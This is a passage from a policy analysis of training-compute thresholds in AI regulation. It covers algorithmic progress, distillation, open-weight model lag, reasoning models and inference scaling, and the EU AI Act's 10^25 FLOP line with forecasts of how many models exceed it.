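The calculation relies mainly on a steady rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times more compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of ordinary progress. They attribute to it about a fifth of the total gain over the period they studied. Without that contribution, the compute needed for a given capability would halve in about 10 months instead of 8, and a tenfold fall would take 33 months.

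If another 7.2-fold jump came just after the law took effect, a further 1.4-fold improvement would bring the total to tenfold, which would take about five months at the slower background rate. A jump at the top of the interval would by itself exceed tenfold several times over. Another jump has arguably happened already, since Epoch AI judges that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer on some tests.

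### Access and performance

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown partly defended compute as a measure in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguished two effects of better methods. The access effect lets more developers reach an existing capability. The performance effect lets a developer get more capability from the same compute, so those with the most compute can reach capabilities that no one had before.

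As an example of the access effect, a capability that takes a $70 million run of 10^26 FLOP today would cost about $3.3 million after 27 months, at the central rate and with the usual fall in chip prices. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that, under a law meant to prevent dangerous models, the government has to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train such a model, regulation based on compute would probably become impossible.

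Meanwhile, if the leading developers' training compute grows four-fold a year, it rises about 23-fold in those 27 months. With methods ten times as efficient, their effective compute is about 230 times what it was. The newcomers have reached a capability that the leaders had more than two years earlier.

If every developer has equally good methods, the one with the most training compute has the most capable model, however fast methods improve. A compute threshold can then still identify the leading developers, as long as the regulator raises it as developers use more compute, but it cannot also mark a fixed level of danger.

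Developers use different methods, and one with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up if its methods were ten times as good. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a smaller company might narrow the gap. The company could invent better methods, but experiments need compute too, and the richest companies developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It could copy the leaders' methods, but a new training run might take three months, and the leaders can copy its methods too, especially if it publishes its models. It could also train on the output of the leaders' models, which mainly helps followers. Epoch AI guesses that together these narrow a tenfold compute gap by several times but usually don't close it.

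### DeepSeek-V3 and the 10^25 line

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one. It is also less than a tenth of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. DeepSeek nevertheless reported a higher MMLU-Pro score, 75.9% against Llama's 73.3%. Measuring progress from this pair would give a halving time of about six weeks, which is another reason not to rely on pairs of models. Llama used all its parameters for every token, so part of the difference in compute comes from design choices available to both companies.

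DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model R1 most resembled. If that guess is right, a threshold of 10^25 would cover OpenAI's model, which reached the capability first, but not DeepSeek's, which reproduced it, as one would expect from Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument.

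The speed of the reproduction is harder to explain by a common rate of progress. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 came out 130 days after the best closed model had reached the same score. If the leaders' compute grows 4-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold, and a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be about 11 months behind. Even with 10-fold progress in methods, the lag should be seven or eight months. DeepSeek took a little over four. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, several companies reproduced them within months, and the method was new enough that the first improvements took little compute.

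### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the compute used to train the student model, not the teacher. DistilBERT therefore looks more than 30 times as efficient as BERT, although making it required training BERT first. If many of the small models in a data set are distilled, a researcher who fits a line to the models that used the least compute at each level of ability will find very rapid progress. Some of that progress is real for developers matching an existing capability, who do need less compute, but it is weak evidence of how much compute a new capability requires. If the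 largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can produce models of the same ability with less compute, but it cannot by itself produce a better one with another 10^25 FLOP. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's terms, distillation has an access effect and almost no performance effect. Some studies in the table tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress, so distillation cannot explain all of the high estimates.

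DeepSeek's distillations show how much the savings vary. The company used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The table gives scores for three of them on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a collection of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
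| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly equals its teacher on MATH but scores 22 points lower on GPQA. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the first-stage compute needed severalfold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Distillation is therefore a greater concern for a regulator worried about one narrow ability than for one worried about general capability. Epoch AI has weak evidence that the saving across a wide range of tasks is severalfold.

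Distillation adds little training compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of R1's total, not counting the student's original training. No plausible threshold would catch this step alone. Companies can also distil rivals' models without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens.

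### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match the leading models is a practical measure of the access effect. It includes the effects of distillation and copying. For each open-weight release, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on November 4, 2026. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

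Other general measures give fairly similar results. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, and it later found an average of four months for January to May 2026. All these figures count from public release, and the leaders may have had the same abilities in private for some time before then.

The lag is longer for hacking, one of the abilities that regulators worry about most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber tests, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (July 2026), found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the figures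 do not show whether the gap has widened since July.

Given these lags, a regulator whose threshold catches only the most compute-intensive models can learn of a dangerous ability roughly three to seven months before anyone can download it, or somewhat earlier if developers report before release. The lags do not measure how much compute the open-weight models took. A model can be months behind and still exceed a threshold, as Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the European one. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so its first training stage would pass 10^25 FLOP if Amazon used more than about 30 trillion tokens.

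After that, the ability is available whether or not anyone else can afford to train a model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The model was half a year behind the best closed models in cyber ability, and a threshold designed to follow the frontier would by then have been aimed at more advanced models.

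## Reasoning models: compute moves out of the first training stage

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces two charts from the announcement, which show o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning after the first training stage and with the compute the finished model used for each answer. Until then, developers had put nearly all their compute into the first stage, so a threshold on training compute was in practice a threshold on that stage. After o1, they had good reason to use more compute for later training and for answering. Of these two uses, only later training counts as training compute.

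### Training on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or code that has to pass tests.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the model receives 48 mathematics problems at each step and writes 16 attempts at each problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts at a problem are right. The average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these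 differences. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

### More and longer attempts by a finished model

A finished model can also gain accuracy without any further training. Take a made-up test of 100 problems. On 30 of them the model has a 50% chance of success at each attempt, on another 50 it has a 5% chance, and the remaining 20 are beyond it. If its chance on one problem is p and it makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

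1 − (1 − p)^k

If a program can pick out a correct attempt whenever there is one, the expected results are as follows.

| Attempts per problem | Compute per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 17.5 |
| 10 | 10 units | 50 |
| 100 | 100 units | 79.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 units | 80 |

Training compute is the same in every row. Going from 1 to 100 attempts produces a very large gain, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing, because the model cannot solve the last 20 problems at all.

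Many real tasks have no automatic check, so the model has to choose among its own attempts, for example by majority vote. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy, to about 25% with 11 attempts.

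Longer attempts instead help by letting a model use more tokens to check its work. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 90% of the time finishes correctly 35% of the time. If checking lets it correct half of its errors, it gets each step right 95% of the time and finishes correctly 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use long attempts well, so the gains from later training are hard to separate from the gains from longer attempts.

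### How regular the gains are

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the first large study of how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They used more than 400,000 hours of work by Nvidia GB200 chips, including 100,000 hours for a single training run on a model with 8 billion parameters. To measure progress, they set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and recorded the average share of correct attempts, R, as compute C increased. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than the power laws that describe the first training stage:

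R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one of their comparisons, B was about 2. With that value, a run using twice C_mid achieves 80% of the possible gain, and one using four times C_mid achieves 94%. Further compute then adds little unless the developer changes the method, the problems or the model.

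The ceiling depended on how the researchers trained the model. In an early version of their method, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though it slowed progress at first. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. Two developers could therefore spend the same compute on reinforcement learning and end up with quite different models.

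For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. They extrapolated to twice the compute, whereas DeepMind's prediction for Chinchilla extrapolated to almost 200 times the largest budget in one of its methods. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds predictions reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. It reports that the ceiling usually lies far beyond what most researchers can afford. Below the ceiling, it finds that a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fits about as well. A regulator could not tell from the scores of different laboratories' runs which of the two laws holds at the largest scale.

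Ord cites a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI in which increasing inference compute tenfold improved performance as much as increasing first-stage training compute three- to tenfold. The gains often levelled off after inference compute had grown by a few factors of ten, as in the table above.

### GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. At that pace GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That comparison counts only the final training run of each model.

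Epoch AI explains the drop with a rough budget. Under the old approach, a developer might spend $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on post-training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, the developer could match that performance with a first stage costing $20 million and the same $2 million of post-training. If compute is proportional to spending, a model that would have needed slightly more than 10^26 FLOP now needs about 1.1 × 10^25, which is far below the American threshold and just above the European one. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

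OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train the model on, and the compute for experiments, which need more compute on a larger model. It also thinks competition from Anthropic made OpenAI hurry. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A count of operations in the final run leaves out the experiments that much of this money paid for.

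First-stage loss gives an independent view of the same change. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models from a summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is an index of general capability.

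| Model | First-stage loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their index scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss yet scores below both reasoning models. Because o1 and o3 benefit from both better training and longer answers, the table can't separate the two effects. It still shows that the first link in the chain from compute to risk, between compute and loss, can hold while the next, between loss and capability, fails.

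### A pause or a lasting change?

Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of first-stage compute would match it in eight months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the whole compute budget. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

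Post-training did grow about that fast. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the compute used in the first stage, which would be roughly 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips worked equally efficiently in both. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, ten months after o1, and reportedly used about as much compute for its reinforcement learning as for its first stage. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP, several hundred times the figure for R1-Zero, and says the model did not seem to have improved much as a result.

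Growth in total training compute has been slower to resume. Epoch AI's July 2026 summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. At the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020, the record would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Companies usually keep these figures secret, so a larger run may well have taken place.

Anthropic's statements are the best evidence for 2026. In March 2025 the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduces. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less. These models included some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*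 (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. Nesov estimates 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guesses that a run planned for January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. These are an outsider's estimates, and Nesov had just lowered earlier ones by a factor of about four because of the disclosure.

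More than a year after the drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, leading models were still coming out below 10^26, so the drop was more than a brief pause. But it probably didn't end growth permanently. If Nesov is roughly right, the largest models are getting bigger again, while smaller models with heavy post-training follow close behind them.

### What training thresholds still register

When a law counts all training stages, the total includes reinforcement learning, including the compute used to generate the model's practice attempts. In Epoch AI's example of the old budget, tripling post-training increases total compute by only 2%, although with the new techniques it may improve the model as much as tripling the first stage. Once the two stages use equal compute, tripling post-training doubles the total. Reinforcement learning therefore added least to the compute counted toward a threshold in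 2024 and early 2025, when developers gained the most from each additional operation.

Inference compute doesn't count toward the training threshold, however large it becomes. In the September 2026 survey *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari found no duties attached to inference compute, but compared only the European AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and a voluntary British code, not American state laws. Ord notes a partial exception in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers should account for inference compute when they assess a model's risks. This helps only with models that the training threshold or another criterion already covers.

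A duty based on inference would also be hard to assign. The company that trains a model, the company that runs it and the person who asks the question may be three different parties, and only the last two decide how much compute goes into an answer. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already had a commercial technical basis. They work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

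### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that inference scaling lets a model below a compute threshold perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. A developer or user could use an enormous amount of inference compute on a few important questions and ordinary amounts on the rest.

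The example assumes a fairly favourable exchange rate between inference and training compute. If each tenfold increase in inference is worth a tenfold increase in training, the model matches one trained with 10^26 FLOP after 100 times the usual inference compute. If it is worth only a threefold increase, the model needs about 16,000 times the usual amount. The gains also have to continue over that whole range. Ord acknowledges that present techniques often reach a plateau, but replies that companies keep finding ways to extend the gains. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

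Heavy inference also needs a lot of computing capacity. Ord calculates that if a model requires 100 times the inference compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. This limits how much harm or good a new model can do at release and makes stolen or freely downloaded models less useful to anyone without a data centre.

This protection is weaker against misuse that needs only a few answers. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter has about 91 billion parameters and needs about 1.8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.8 × 10^14 operations. Using 10,000 times as much compute raises that to 1.8 × 10^18, which a single Nvidia A100 chip at peak speed would finish in a little over an hour and a half. A million such answers would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as training the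 model. Running a large fraud or a fleet of hacking agents would therefore require a data centre, but getting help with one step in making a weapon would not. Ord makes the same distinction and concludes that inference scaling could increase the danger from misuse that depends on only a few tasks.

Large amounts of inference compute are also becoming easier to find. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Google and Meta laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Lawmakers who set a threshold on training compute therefore cannot assume that inference compute will stay scarce outside the leading companies.

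### Why strong base models still matter

A stronger reply to Ord is that the new techniques work best on models that have already had extensive first-stage training. When Khatri and colleagues applied their method to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. Likewise, more attempts help only on problems the model sometimes solves.

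OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, evidently regards the first stage as important. In November 2026 he proposed perplexity, which is equivalent to first-stage loss, as a shared measure of the leading models' capability, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan considers perplexity useful for research but unsafe as the sole basis for a limit, partly because companies subject to that limit would shift effort toward reinforcement learning.

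Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress is possible without a better base model. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. The other half of the progress thus came with better base models, which can result from better data or more compute. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models or to a future in which companies could improve only the later stages.

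These findings suggest that capability still rises with compute, but the relevant compute now includes reinforcement learning and inference, and the improvement per operation differs between stages. A given training total therefore corresponds to a wider range of abilities than it did before o1. Ord does not think regulators should abandon training thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with large amounts of compute, and these also benefit from longer answers.

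That defence works for a threshold meant to find the leading developers, provided the threshold is low enough. McCandlish's disclosure shows that 10^26 was already too high in 2026 to catch every model that advanced the frontier. Inference is a more serious problem for a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger, because the same model can be above that level for one user and below it for another. Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their post-training prepares them for heavy inference. A regulator would then have to decide which post-training qualifies, and would lose much of the simplicity of a single count.

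## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose the risks the law is concerned with. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also include a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. EU negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, and the threshold was still 10^25 in late November 2026.

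### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), the Act treats a model's capabilities as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the leading general-purpose models. This standard therefore rises as the leading models improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls it an "initial threshold" and says the Commission should adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve.

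A model with high-impact capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, roughly the risk of serious harm across the EU's market or society. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins, because they have committed the chips by then.

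With the notification, the developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. Because the law measures those against the most advanced models, the case for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP gets stronger each year as the most advanced models improve. But the Commission has to examine each claim separately, so its staff's capacity limits how quickly rebuttals can correct over-inclusion.

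The Commission can also designate models that the threshold misses as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the number of business customers and other registered users. This power could cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But test results and user numbers are available only once a model exists, so designation loses the early warning that makes compute attractive to regulators.

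### How the Commission counts

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use two thresholds. A model that can generate text, images or video counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, and the systemic-risk presumption applies above 10^25. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, shows that the Commission had proposed 10^22 for the lower threshold earlier that year. The Commission raised it tenfold before the duties began in August 2025.

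The higher threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes the first training stage, later training such as fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes). Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the first stage, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic text and 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the presumption applies even though no single stage reaches the threshold. If synthetic data did not count, developers could lower their totals by using one model to generate better training data for another.

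Erben and colleagues also have a practical reason to favour counting nearly all compute. A developer who measures compute from chip records cannot easily separate two processes that run on the same chips, so each exemption makes the total harder to establish. Erben and colleagues warn, too, that any definition encourages designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for the result as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over thirty times the compute Meta used to fine-tune it. The step that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 would also have fallen below the one-third threshold, since the available estimates put it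 at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of V3's compute. If a different company had carried out that step, it would have made one of the most capable models of early 2025 without becoming the model's provider under this test.

Smaller versions of a large model are harder to exempt because, as Technology's Legal Edge reports, they still count as general-purpose if the larger model did.

### From four models to at least 33

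GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model above 10^25 FLOP. Four models were above it by the end of that year, when negotiators reached their agreement, and 24 by the end of 2024. In June 2025 Epoch AI listed 33, from 12 developers. It named another 22 that were probably below the threshold but might have been above it. No newer total has appeared, and Epoch AI's page still gave the 2025 figure in November 2026.

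Much of that list is guesswork. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Where developers publish nothing, it often infers compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models whose compute is known. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, so it would have wrongly put the model above the threshold. Six of the listed models, including Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, are within about 20% of 10^25, which is less than the 30% error the Commission tolerates.

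The number of models has grown because training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run has grown more slowly. In December 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. In mid-2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the threshold.

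Cheaper hardware has had a smaller effect. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices have fallen accordingly, a 10^25 FLOP training run that Heim and Koessler priced at about $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $3 million today.

### A forecast to 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models and worked from the total supply of compute down to individual models.

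1. Total supply. One source implied that compute for AI would grow 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight and arrived at 4.1-fold.
2. Training share. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Largest run. They let the biggest model of each year take between 5% and 50% of all training compute.
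4. Distribution. From 2017 to 2023, models in each tenfold band of size together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band below. They assumed that this pattern would continue, and filled each band with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out.

In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 90% of all training compute, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for two models as large as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, or for 12 models of 10^25 FLOP each. The number of models above a threshold therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is, and the assumption about concentration has the least evidence behind it.

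The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 90% interval in brackets. The first two columns of results are running totals, and the last counts only models released in that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 by year's end | Above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
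| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of regulated models may be lower than these figures, because some developers will never offer their models in the EU and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. It may also be higher, since the database leaves out obscure models and the forecast excludes companies that modify existing ones.

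Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the predicted interval. That was an easy test, since they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023. For the end of 2024 the method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24, but Kumar and Manning had set that year's largest model to its actual size. The count of 33 in June 2025 is the first real check. If the second half of 2025 added as many models as the first, the year ended with about 42, close to the forecast of 45. For 2026 the evidence is only indirect. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and the forecast implied 32 new ones that year.

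The forecast for 10^26 looks too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Both forecasts predate GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than its predecessor. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Companies publish too little for an exact count, but the number of models above 10^26 is probably nearer the bottom of both forecast ranges than the middle.

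The last column, the most useful for a legislature, shows that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would catch about 15 new models every year, while the total above 10^25 would more than triple between 2025 and 2028. The yearly number stays steady on the assumption that the distribution of compute around the largest model won't change. But such a threshold could move abruptly. It would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP until February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. The threshold would then have risen ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25, although no other developer's models had changed. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only six, including Grok-3, are above that level.

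### Three years of review

The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Act has no timetable for amending the threshold and, as Ansari points out, no formula for adjusting it.

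Pressure to revise the threshold began before the duties applied. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September.

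In an outside study that does not represent the Commission's position, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that although better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, society's growing ability to cope with a given capability and the regulator's limited capacity to assess models are reasons to raise it. They decided that the threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and leave the spread of older capabilities to other rules, because a lower threshold would also cover many obsolete models.

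In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to changing it.

Lawmakers then could have changed the number themselves through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that became law in 2026. Mondaq reports that the package postponed the duties for many high-risk uses of AI, such as in employment and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The European Commission's official copy of *Article 51*, which sets the number, shows no amendment as of 27 July 2026.

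The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is right, there will be about two models above the threshold for each person in the unit.

### Too low for its purpose, but 10^26 would be too high

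So far, the main problem with the European threshold is that it has come to cover too many models. The Act is meant to catch the most advanced models, but the threshold now also covers GPT-4 and others that fell behind long ago. The underlying regularity hasn't failed. The amount of compute that marks an advanced model has risen, so a higher threshold would fix most of the problem.

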